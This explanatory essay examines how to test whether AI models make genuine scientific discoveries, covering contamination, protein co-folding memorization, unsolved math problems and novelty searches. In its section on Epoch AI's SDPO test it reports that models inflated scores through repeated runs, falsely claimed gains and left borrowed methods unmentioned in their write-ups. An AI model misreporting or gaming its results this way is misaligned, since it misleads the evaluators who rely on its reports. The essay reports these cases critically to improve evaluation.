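Accepting more answers as correct credits more good predictions, but also more lucky guesses. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) accepts several answers. In 125 of its 500 tasks, a model picks the research direction most likely to gain momentum, and each task has about four acceptable alternatives on average. This is fairer to near misses, but if five of ten options counted, a random guess would be right half the time. The researchers also had experts check that evidence from before the cutoff pointed towards each answer, so that models aren't penalized for failing to predict chance developments.

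*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids matching. In one of its tasks, a model sees four conference papers from 2025 and picks the one that will collect the most citations, so random guessing scores 25%. This tests whether a model can judge other people's ideas, which is useful but different from coming up with new ones. The test also leaks a small amount of later information, because the citation counts it supplies for older papers date from October 2025, after the four papers came out.

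For tests in which models do propose ideas, an evaluator can limit both kinds of error as follows:

1. Fix the period, the set of later papers, the judge and the threshold for a match before seeing any predictions.
2. Require each idea to name a problem, a method and an expected result. "Better retrieval for medical questions" can hardly fail, while an idea that names the technique and predicts where it will help can.
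3. Limit the number of ideas, count empty places as misses, and let each paper support only one idea. Report the share of ideas matched, since the share of rounds with at least one match rises quickly with the number of attempts.
4. Mix in earlier papers and copied predictions without telling the judge, and subtract the rate at which they match.
5. Have people check a sample of the accepted pairs and a sample of the rejected ones. Also search beyond the closest ten papers, since the true match may be further down.
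6. Label the remaining ideas "unmatched" instead of "wrong", and repeat the search a year later. Where possible, try out a few of them.

### Running the method instead of matching it

If an idea is a method with a measurable effect, an evaluator can judge it by running it, whether or not it resembles the published method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI withheld a 2026 training technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. This is a much smaller idea than the theory of gravity that the Einstein test would withhold.

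GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Any technique could count, so a good idea that differed from SDPO would still have scored well.

GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training, so it achieved 15% over the same running time. It seems to have drawn on older methods that the model had access to. Claude Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance, despite the claim in the model's output that it had.

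Measured gains can also come from luck. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, and both wrote in their working notes that this would inflate the scores. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point between runs, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Epoch AI excluded these gains, but GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeated runs. An evaluator therefore needs to rerun the final method a fixed number of times and average the results.

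Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did better, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its write-up, though it had searched the provided code for that name. Anyone who read only the score and the write-up could have credited it with inventing the method.

Knowing the technique still wasn't enough to match the original result, and Claude Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. Some of the shortfall in the main test must therefore come from difficulty in carrying out the idea rather than in thinking of it. To judge a model's inventiveness, it would be better to compare its result with its own gain when given the paper than with SDPO's full gain. For example, if a model reached 60% of SDPO's gain with the paper and 15% without it, the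 missing idea would account for 45 points of the shortfall and poor execution for the other 40. Even then, the test would cover only one technique, and a model might do much better or worse on another.

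## Ruling out other explanations for a correct prediction

A finding can become public after a model's training ends and still be nearly identical to something the model has read. DESI's 2025 result pointed the same way as its 2024 result, so a model that repeated the 2024 conclusion would have been right. The 2024 paper isn't a semantic duplicate, because it doesn't state the 2025 result. Checking dates can't rule out such repetition, so an evaluator has to remove the shortcut the model may be using and see whether the model still predicts correctly.

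### Structures that are new only by date

The Protein Data Bank puts a release date on every structure, which makes a temporal holdout possible. Developers have used it to test co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3, which predict the shape of a protein together with the position of a ligand (a small molecule that binds to the protein, as many drugs do). However, Walters explains in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* that crystallographers often deposit structures similar or even identical to earlier ones. Walters found eight structures in PoseBusters, a widely used test set, that nearly match structures from before 2021.

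CASP, a series of blind tests that began in 1994, keeps the answers out of the training data. Its organizers obtain structures that laboratories have solved but not released, and teams submit their predictions before the structures come out. For the sixteenth round, pharmaceutical companies supplied unreleased protein–ligand structures. But *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) points out that there were few of them and that the Protein Data Bank already held very similar ones. On some targets, methods that borrowed from known structures did as well as AlphaFold 3.

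CAMEO, a continuous test of prediction servers, sent out 631 targets in one year and classed only 35 as hard. A naive baseline that looks up stored AlphaFold predictions returned a structure for 310 of the targets, with an average accuracy of 85.9 out of 100.

Success in CASP need not come from copying. AlphaFold 2, which easily won the 2020 round, also did well on difficult proteins with no relative of known structure. Škrinjar and colleagues attribute this to the billions of protein sequences that biologists have collected. If two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other across species, so a set of related sequences contains clues to the shape. AlphaFold 2 did worse on proteins without related sequences, as you would expect from a system that infers structure from indirect evidence.

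### Accuracy by similarity to the training data

To separate new structures from near-copies, Škrinjar and colleagues built a benchmark called Runs N' Poses. It contains 2,600 protein–ligand systems released after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff of the four models they tested (AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1). They compared each system with its closest match in the training data:

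similarity = pocket coverage × ligand overlap

Pocket coverage is the share of the binding pocket that the two proteins have in common. Ligand overlap compares the shape, position and chemical features of the two bound ligands. With 90% coverage and 80% overlap, a system scores 72 out of 100. If a ligand sat differently in the same pocket and the overlap were only 20%, the score would be 18.

A prediction counted as correct if the ligand's atoms were typically within 2 ångströms (one to two atom widths) of their true positions and its contacts with the protein were accurate enough. Accuracy fell steadily as similarity fell. Three-quarters of the ligands scored above 50 for similarity. In PoseBusters, 87% of the complexes did, which helps explain why models do so well on it.

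The decline is hard to see in an average over the whole benchmark. Polaris hosts a version of *Runs N' Poses* with 2,073 systems, including 477 in the most similar group (80–100) and only 76 in the least similar (0–20). Getting all 76 wrong would lower a model's overall score by less than 4 percentage points.

Other researchers have since published figures for the difficult cases. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) covers 90 ligands from the 0–20 group. *MIRAGE* (2026) compares 50 "novel" targets with 50 "redundant" ones that resemble the training data.

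| Source | Model | Correct on least similar items | Correct on similar items |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* | AlphaFold 3 | 28.9% | – |
| | ESMFold2 | 27.8% | – |
| | Protenix | 21.1% | – |
| | OpenDDE | 15.6% | – |
| *MIRAGE* | Chai-1 | 28% | 64% |
| | Boltz-2, protein sequence only | 2% | 66% |
| | Boltz-2, with related sequences | 46% | 66% |

*Pearl* (2025) reports that AlphaFold 3 scored 74.4% on all of Runs N' Poses. That figure takes the best of five attempts, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 28.9%, but the difference in scoring is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

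Models might do worse on unfamiliar systems because those systems are harder. Škrinjar and colleagues tested this by giving a conventional docking program the true shape of each protein and the location of its pocket. The program did about equally well at every level of similarity to the training data, which is good evidence that the physics of the unfamiliar systems isn't unusually difficult. However, a pocket's shape depends on the ligand in it, so the true protein shape already gave the program much of the information it needed to place the ligand.

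They also tried copying the closest training structure by laying the new ligand over the old one. In the groups most similar to the training data, this came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy, especially when they graded only the ligand's position, so a correct prediction there is little evidence of anything beyond copying. Even the successes in the least similar groups came mainly from ligands with over a hundred close analogues in the training data, such as the cofactors that many proteins share.

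Memorization only partly explains the results for Boltz-2. Adding related sequences turned failures into successes on 22 of its 50 novel targets and caused no new failures, while its score on redundant targets stayed the same. The model had been failing partly because it lacked evidence, which familiar structures had made up for on the redundant targets. An evaluator who sees a low score on unfamiliar items should therefore check that the model had the information it needed to infer the answer.

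The low accuracy isn't a fixed limit either. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-discovery company spun out of Google DeepMind, announced a system that more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy in the 0–20 group. Clinical Laboratory International reports scores of 50% for the new system and 23.3% for AlphaFold 3. But the company has kept the system private, as Scientific American reported, so outsiders can't repeat the test or check the training data for near-copies.

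Whether a protein counts as new depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Developers had often treated a protein as new if less than 40% of its sequence matched any training protein. Škrinjar and colleagues found many that passed this filter but had the same fold, pocket and binding position as a training structure. Their own measure requires the true position of the ligand, so it can be used to grade predictions but not to decide which new ones to trust. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) tested a measure that doesn't require the true position. They had seven models predict each structure 25 times and measured how closely the predictions agreed. Agreement ranked a correct prediction above an incorrect one 87% of the time, compared with 76% for a standard confidence score. It also did better than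 similarity to the training data, so similarity explains only part of a model's success.

For questions about papers, an evaluator could identify the earlier finding closest to each new one and record whether repeating it would have given the right answer. The share of questions this method gets right is the baseline a model has to beat.

### Success without understanding

A model can also succeed on an unfamiliar item by using patterns that have little to do with the science. In a relevant experiment, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on about 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. They trained a second set on the same papers with every character in reverse order, so that "neuron" became "noruen", and built a separate tokenizer for the reversed text.

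Both sets of models were tested on BrainBench, which involves picking the real abstract over an altered one. The backward models, which processed the abstracts in reverse, scored slightly higher than the forward models, though the difference wasn't significant. The largest models of both kinds, with 774 million parameters, beat the human experts. The backward models were worse at predicting text in general, and the difficulty of the questions for them had an even weaker correlation with their difficulty for people (0.05, against 0.13 for the forward models).

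Luo and colleagues conclude that language models are general pattern learners, and that good scores on language tasks are poor evidence that they process language as people do. The experiment supports this because the models learned neuroscience from text reversed letter by letter, which is not how people learn it.

The experiment can't show that the models understood nothing. Reversing a text destroys no information, because reversing it again restores the original, so every link between a method and its usual result is still there. A model could do as well backwards as forwards whether it had learned real neuroscience or shallow associations. With only 200 questions and three pairs of models, the comparison could also have missed a difference of several points.

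A better test is to change the input in a way that should change the answer. Walters describes an experiment in which Matthew Masters and colleagues altered the binding sites of three proteins and used AlphaFold 3 to place the same ligands again. They first replaced every nearby amino acid with glycine, the smallest, which removed most of what held the ligand in place. In a second version they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to crowd the ligand out, and in a third they used amino acids with properties unlike the originals. In eight of the nine cases, AlphaFold 3 still put the ligand within 2 ångströms of its position in the original protein.

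That looks like a remembered answer. But three proteins are a small sample, and the model has to put the ligand somewhere because it has no way to indicate that the ligand no longer binds. An evaluator could run a similar test with BrainBench by changing the method in an abstract so that neuroscientists would expect the opposite result. A model that kept choosing the published result would not be basing its answer on the method described.

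### Removing meaningful labels

When a model predicts numbers from a table, the column names may help it more than the data do. A column name such as "beam depth" indicates which formulas apply, and it may also lead the model to recall a particular data set. *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much the names contribute.

They gave five language models rows from 20 scientific data sets, with up to 100 solved examples, and asked for the missing value in new rows. Two of the models had open weights (DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B), and three were proprietary (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5). As a baseline, they trained supervised programs on the same examples. These learn from the numbers alone, and the three best were TabPFN, XGBoost and a random forest. The score was

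R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A perfect set of predictions scores 1. Always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

With five examples, the language models had a median R² of 0.346 and the baselines had −0.081. With 100 examples, the scores were almost equal, at 0.865 and 0.846. The researchers then changed the names and repeated the five-example test.

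| Names in the table | Gain in R² over no names |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.343 |
| Correct, but with the numbers rescaled | 0.234 |
| Correct names attached to the wrong columns | 0.046 |
| Names from an unrelated field | −0.063 |

Without column names, the language models could predict almost nothing from five examples. Their whole advantage over the baselines came from the names, and they had it only when each name matched its column.

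The benefit of names could still come from memory of the data sets, because removing the names also removes the cue for recalling the data. To guard against that, Ma and colleagues included six data sets released after all five models' cutoffs. With 100 examples, the language models scored between 0.76 and 0.90 on these and the baselines between 0.83 and 0.85. But names add only 0.04 with 100 examples, so these scores are weak evidence of where the benefit comes from. The five-example results are more useful. The language models beat the baselines on five of the six data sets and tied on the other.

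Three of the six data sets are also new mainly because of their date. They contain June 2026 records from bike-share and bus services that have published similar data for years, so a model could know the usual level of traffic from older records. The other three are laboratory data sets, two on 3D-printed materials and one on hydrogen storage. On these, the language models led by 0.34 to 0.61 with five examples, which is the study's best evidence against simple recall. Another 11 of the 20 data sets had never been public, although papers based on them might have been.

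In a separate experiment, the researchers used textbook formulas to test what the models get from a column's name. The sag of a loaded beam is proportional to 1/(width × depth³), so a beam 100 units wide and 200 deep sags a quarter as much as one 200 wide and 100 deep. In every example the models saw, the width equalled the depth, so they could tell the two columns apart only by their names.

When the researchers swapped the two names, the predictions usually swapped too. Without names, the models showed no preference. They were applying a known formula to new numbers, not recalling an answer or discovering a law.

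Such knowledge can mislead a model when the data contradict it. The researchers replaced all five examples with ones that contradicted what the column names suggested. On a scale from +1 (following the names) to −1 (following the contrary examples), the models scored −0.24 with the names shown and −0.86 without them. The names influenced Gemini 3 Flash the most and DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly at all. A model that relies this heavily on established knowledge will do well on ordinary science but may disregard measurements that would overturn that knowledge.

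### Changing the training data

The controls so far change the test, but Uzunoglu and colleagues changed the training data to see which kinds lead models to give more correct answers that aren't in the data.

Their theory starts from an old problem in statistics. If someone has observed 10,000 items, how likely is the next one to be of a kind not yet seen? The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 1,200 kinds occur once, then

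chance of something new ≈ 1,200 / 10,000 = 12%

This works because an observation picked at random from the 10,000 has a 12% chance of being the only one of its kind, which would make it new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999. The next observation should have about the same chance of being new.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, call a fact that occurs once a monofact, and the 12% the monofact rate. They build on a 2024 proof by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which treats the rate as bad news. A well-calibrated model should produce unseen statements about as often as the world does, and if nearly all unseen statements are false, it will produce falsehoods at roughly that rate. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that discoveries are unseen statements too. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements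 that the evidence makes plausible, each with a probability of being true between α and β. The model's chance of producing a discovery then has a ceiling:

P(discovery) ≤ β × (monofact rate + calibration error + sampling error)

With a rate of 12% and β = 0.5, the ceiling is 6% if both errors are zero. For 10,000 observations, the sampling error at 95% confidence is about 3.5 points, which raises the ceiling to nearly 8%. There is also a floor, which falls as more of the model's unseen statements lie outside the frontier. On the frontier, the ratio of discoveries to falsehoods must be between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If α is 0.2 and β is 0.5, the model produces between one and four falsehoods for every discovery. Nobody knows how to measure α and β for a real field, so the formulas can't yet give numerical predictions.

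To test the relationship, the researchers further trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, on data sets of equal size with monofact rates from 0 to 100%. In materials science, a monofact was a set of chemical elements that occurred in only one training example. The training materials came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a large public database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 copy. The model received the elements, some target properties and the crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed, and had to give the exact formula. The table shows how often gpt-oss-20b succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

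| Monofact rate | Correct, with crystal structure | Correct, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 27.8% | 20.6% |

Success also rose with the monofact rate in genomics, where the models had to find the single change to a 200-letter DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of gene activity.

In materials, success rose with the monofact rate even when the number of different sets of elements stayed the same, so a more varied data set in that sense can't be the cause. The researchers tested this with data sets that each had 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 sets of elements. At a monofact rate of zero, each set of elements occurred twice. At 40%, 4,000 of them occurred once and the other 1,000 occurred six times each. The researchers didn't repeat this check in genomics.

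The effect disappeared when they trained the model on the same data three or five times. By then its calibration was worse, particularly at high monofact rates, which fits the theory. The theory also predicts that more monofacts should lead to more unseen statements, both true and false. This happened with held-out materials from the 2024 copy but not with the 2025 materials, where 98–99% of the model's output was unseen at every monofact rate and a higher rate only made more of it correct. The researchers attribute this to the difference between the two copies, which the theory doesn't cover.

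The task is also easier than the word "discovery" suggests. At the highest monofact rate, the model found the formula 13.9% of the time from the list of elements alone, half its success rate when given all the information. Chemists know many common ratios, and 16 attempts allow many guesses.

The database dates also don't prove that the test materials were new to the original models. A compound can enter a database years after a paper first described it, so the pretraining data could have included some of the test materials before the models' 2024 cutoffs. The test materials were less predictable to both models than the training ones, and 72% of them contained a combination of elements found in none of the training examples. This makes copying from the added examples unlikely, but it doesn't rule out knowledge from pretraining.

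These doubts don't undermine the comparison between monofact rates, because every version of a model had the same pretraining and took the same test. The comparison is good evidence that the make-up of the training data affects how often a model gets an unseen answer right. But the gain was 6.5 points on top of 21.3, so most of the successes at the highest rate would probably have happened without any monofacts.

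### Invented worlds

The surest way to keep a law out of a model's training data is to invent the law. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) describes one such attempt by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha built Albert, a system in which different AI agents make first observations, propose theories, carry out experiments, manage the project and condense its records. They put Albert into five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Albert had to experiment to find each world's hidden laws, which were unlike those on Earth.

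ARIA reports that leading models improved sharply but unevenly at this in the six months before June 2026, with different models succeeding in different worlds. In a sixth simulation, Albert had to mix 40 base compounds into the best possible alloy. Each experiment carried a charge, so Albert also had to decide when to stop. The researchers compared four designs, from simple tool use to a version that could write its own optimization code and keep a long-term memory. The added features brought almost no automatic benefit.

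A model that succeeds in a world with an invented law can't be recalling that law, and no search of training data could guarantee this as strongly. The model may still be recognizing a familiar form, because people write the hidden laws, and someone who wants a strange law of gravity may just change the inverse square to an inverse cube. A model that tries the usual kinds of equation will find that quickly. Failure is also ambiguous. A model that relies heavily on familiar names, as Gemini 3 Flash did, could do badly in a world where "mass" behaves strangely, even though the same habit helps it on Earth. Running each world under different labels would help separate these possibilities.

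| Labels | Law | What success requires |
|---|---|---|
| Real names | Real | Recall may be enough |
| Neutral codes | Real | Finding the law from data, or recognizing its form |
| Real names | Invented | Overruling what the model has learned |
| Neutral codes | Invented | Finding the law from data |

A simulated world with no papers can't test how well a model uses earlier research. In the study of variable names, models with five examples had almost no predictive power until they could use what they had read. Scientists are often in that position, with few measurements and a large literature. They have to find the earlier papers that matter, notice when two of them conflict, and decide which to trust. Swanson formed his fish-oil hypothesis by connecting two groups of papers that nobody had put together, without running a new experiment.

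An evaluator could write a scientific literature for an invented world, consisting of a few hundred short, dated reports, some of them wrong. Two findings in the reports would together imply a third that no report states. The evaluator would know everything the model had read about that world, and no model could have seen the answer before. It would be hard to write the reports without making the connection too easy to find, because the writer would know how the two findings fit together.

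## Using unsolved problems and checking that an answer is new

An unsolved problem is the strictest kind of holdout because nobody knows the answer. A model can't have read it in training, find it with a search engine, or infer it from the wording of the question. Someone who invents a test, by contrast, knows the answer and can accidentally give it away. Even Epoch AI's rediscovery test had to keep an existing paper away from the models.

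An evaluator still needs a way to grade the answer without an answer key. Mathematics works well because a specialist or a program can check a proof, whereas a proposed drug needs a trial. The grade must depend on the proof alone, since a model may well guess correctly whether a conjecture is true. The evaluator must also confirm that the problem is unsolved, which is harder than it sounds.

AI solved many open problems in autumn 2026. *Open No More* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity, reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. According to Scientific American, a team at Anthropic also thought of using Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for nearly 170 years and that most serious mathematicians avoided.

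### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether any assignment of values to true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition involves three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, so trying every one soon becomes impractical as n grows. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case. If ETH is true, better algorithms might lower the constant in the exponent, but not to zero.

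OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026. Fortnow's account, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the new algorithm's running time as, apart from a much smaller factor,

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

If the constant hidden in the O is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is n when there are 2¹⁶ variables, n/2 when there are 2²⁵⁶, and n/16 when there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. The fraction of n tends to zero, so no fixed c can work.

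It shrinks so slowly that the algorithm has no practical use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Nobody can confirm the result by running the algorithm and timing it, so confirming it depends entirely on checking the proof.

Anthropic posted its own refutation a day later. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Outsiders have no evidence for that date beyond Anthropic's own statement.

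It is very unlikely that either model was recalling an earlier refutation, because researchers had based many other results on ETH and would have noticed if someone had disproved it. The models also weren't just following the literature's usual assumption, since they reached the opposite conclusion.

The source of the ideas is less clear. Anthropic's paper cites 92 earlier works, on subjects as far apart as the complexity of tensors (many-dimensional tables of numbers) and the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. The proof may contain a new idea, or it may combine known ones in a way nobody had tried. Either would count as inference, but they suggest different limits. Fortnow maintains in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that P versus NP, the field's most famous open question, needs techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. But Fortnow also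 admits failing to imagine in 2022 that AI would be finding proofs within five years.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones. People writing in Lean have to spell out details they would skip on paper. Fortnow's *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of an argument that needs nᵏ/2ⁿ to be less than 1. For k = 2 this fails when n is 2, 3 or 4, so the Lean proof has to treat short inputs separately. If the program accepts a proof, the formal statement being proved is correct.

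Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems in its 6 October release. Four days later, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. Szeider did make this comparison for the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) and found that OpenAI's Lean statement expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

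Lean can't show whether the ideas in a proof are new. It would accept a proof that a model had translated from a 1970 paper. A specialist has to find the proof's crucial step and check whether anyone has used it before. AI-written proofs can make that step hard to find. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen, a specialist, complains that one OpenAI proof explains the routine set-up at length and then introduces its crucial step deep in the paper, without comment. Yuen asks to hear from experts who find the calculations familiar.

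### First Proof

A less demanding test uses solved problems whose solutions haven't been published. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could try them. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026), and experts thought at least five of the model's proofs were probably correct. But the organisers didn't grade the answers or check how much people had helped produce them.

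The organisers fixed both flaws in the second round, which Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. Mathematicians contributed problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. The organisers tested several models on them and dropped two problems because the answers followed easily from existing papers. They then ran four AI systems themselves, with no human help, and about 30 experts graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them.

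| Round | Who ran the systems | Best single system | Problems solved by at least one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Participants | No official grades | No official grades |
| June 2026 | First Proof | ProofCouncil, 6 or 7 of 10 (reports differ) | 7 of 10 |
| October 2026 | First Proof | ProofCouncil, 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

ProofCouncil, built by a mostly academic team, combines several commercial models. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven problems for a total of $36, while ProofCouncil cost $1,888, according to First Proof (2026). A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none. The improvement since June is less certain than it looks, because the problems were different and there were only ten. A score of nine out of ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

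An unpublished answer can also be close to a published one. Several years before First Proof, Richard Schwartz proved that a paper strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a smooth Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. For First Proof, he asked for a similar result about strips made of triangles that stretch and shrink, so that a model couldn't simply quote the theorem. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting Schwartz's published proof. Two even reused its labels without citing it.

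This still counts as inference, since no document stated the new result. But although the original problem had been open for almost 50 years, Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew the published proof could solve the new version fairly quickly. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes First Proof as a test on "genuinely novel mathematics", which is true of the answers but not always of the methods.

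On another problem, about a randomly disturbed equation, one system found an approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. On a problem in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress. 王 (2026) reports in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* that Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, suggested the unsolved problems may be further from published work rather than harder. To test this, referees could rate each problem's distance from the nearest published proof before any system tries it, much as Škrinjar and colleagues measured the similarity of protein structures to training data.

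### Erdős problems that were already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and Weil deleted his announcement.

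Finding those papers was useful, but it was search rather than inference. The episode also shows that a list of open problems reflects what its editor knows. The fewer people who work on a problem, the more easily a solution can go unnoticed. An unnoticed solution was much less likely for ETH than for an obscure question about whole numbers.

Recent conjectures may also have been settled already. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, sampled 200 conjectures from new arXiv papers and had GPT models try to settle them. Even after two rounds of AI screening to remove conjectures that weren't really open, nine of the models' proofs were of conjectures that a later preprint or a revision of the original paper had already settled. In three of the nine, the model also gave an independent argument, so the existence of an earlier proof doesn't show that a model copied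 it.

Many other answers were new but easy, since a conjecture may be open only because nobody has spent a few hours on it. An AI reviewer classed about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two attempts as ones a specialist would routinely try. Some relied on an oversight in the conjecture's wording.

### Searching for an earlier answer

An evaluator can check whether an AI-generated answer is new as follows:

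1. **Search for the statement.** Record the date on which the model produced its answer, then search for the result in its usual wording. Include every version of the paper that posed the problem.
2. **Search for equivalent and stronger forms.** A clique is a group of points in a network that are all joined to each other. If ETH is true, finding the largest clique among n points takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. Someone who had published a fast enough clique algorithm would therefore have refuted ETH, perhaps without mentioning 3-SAT.
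3. **Search for the main lemma.** Describe the decisive step without the problem's own vocabulary, since the same step may appear in another field. For the First Proof problem about triangles, a search for the statement would have found nothing, but a search for the key step could have found Schwartz's paper.
4. **Follow the citations.** Read the works that the proof cites, then look at later papers that cite those works. Don't rely on the proof's own reference list, because First Proof's referees often found important sources missing.
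5. **Read the model's search log.** In the first attempt by Jenne and colleagues, the models made a median of 18 web searches per conjecture, and any of these could have turned up the answer.
6. **Ask specialists.** Show the main lemma to at least two people, including one from the field it seems to come from, and ask where they have seen it before. On one First Proof problem, referees recognised a technique from work by Dan Turetsky that two of the systems hadn't cited.
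7. **Report the scope of the search.** Write "no earlier source found", with the databases and the date, and correct it if someone finds one.

A second AI model can do much of the searching, as GPT-5 did for the Erdős problems. But it will miss older papers that aren't online and ideas that experts know but never wrote down.

### A dispute over unpublished work

Even a complete archive contains only public work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October.

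Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026) had reported Anthropic's statement that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't read them.

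Both accounts could be largely true. Two groups often make the same discovery independently, and people could have steered the agents without knowing about the Copenhagen work. Searching published papers can't settle the question, because the Copenhagen team hadn't published. The full record of the agents' instructions would be better evidence, along with an outside audit of what went into Claude's training and who could read the transcripts.

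First Proof's rules reduce this risk. Contributors may not discuss their problems with any AI system unless the provider agrees not to keep the exchange. In the second round, the organisers didn't test the problems on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro beforehand because it wasn't available on those terms. Evaluators who use unpublished results should ask every member of a research team whether they have discussed the work with an AI system whose provider may keep the exchange, since one person's request for help with a draft could expose the answer.

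### Successes without a success rate

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, use the phrase "a numerator without a denominator" for company announcements that give the number of open problems a model has solved but not the number it tried. A model that solved 20 problems would have a success rate of 80% if it had tried 25, and 0.1% if it had tried 20,000.

OpenAI did say how many problems it gave the model for its October release. The total was about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the 372 in the release are about 9%. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved only 63% of those 372, or about 6% of all the problems it was given. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement had a rate of 45%. Such figures depend heavily on which problems a company chooses.

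They also depend on how much people helped. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't check this for the rest.

A list fixed in advance avoids most of these difficulties. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still listed as open in August 2026, favouring interesting and difficult ones. Each AI model had a budget of $300 per problem, worked without human help, and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. The evaluators reported every failure.

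| Test | How the problems were chosen | Problems | Settled | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenne and colleagues | Random sample of recent conjectures | 200 | 125 proposed answers | AI review, which 84% passed |
| First Proof, October 2026 | Solved but unpublished | 10 | 7 by GPT-6 Astra | Expert referees |
| OpenAI's October release | Chosen by OpenAI | About 4,000 | 372, some only partly | Lean for 42% |
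| FrontierMath Erdős | Chosen by Bloom from open problems | 68 | 2 by GPT-6 Astra, none by four other models | Lean |

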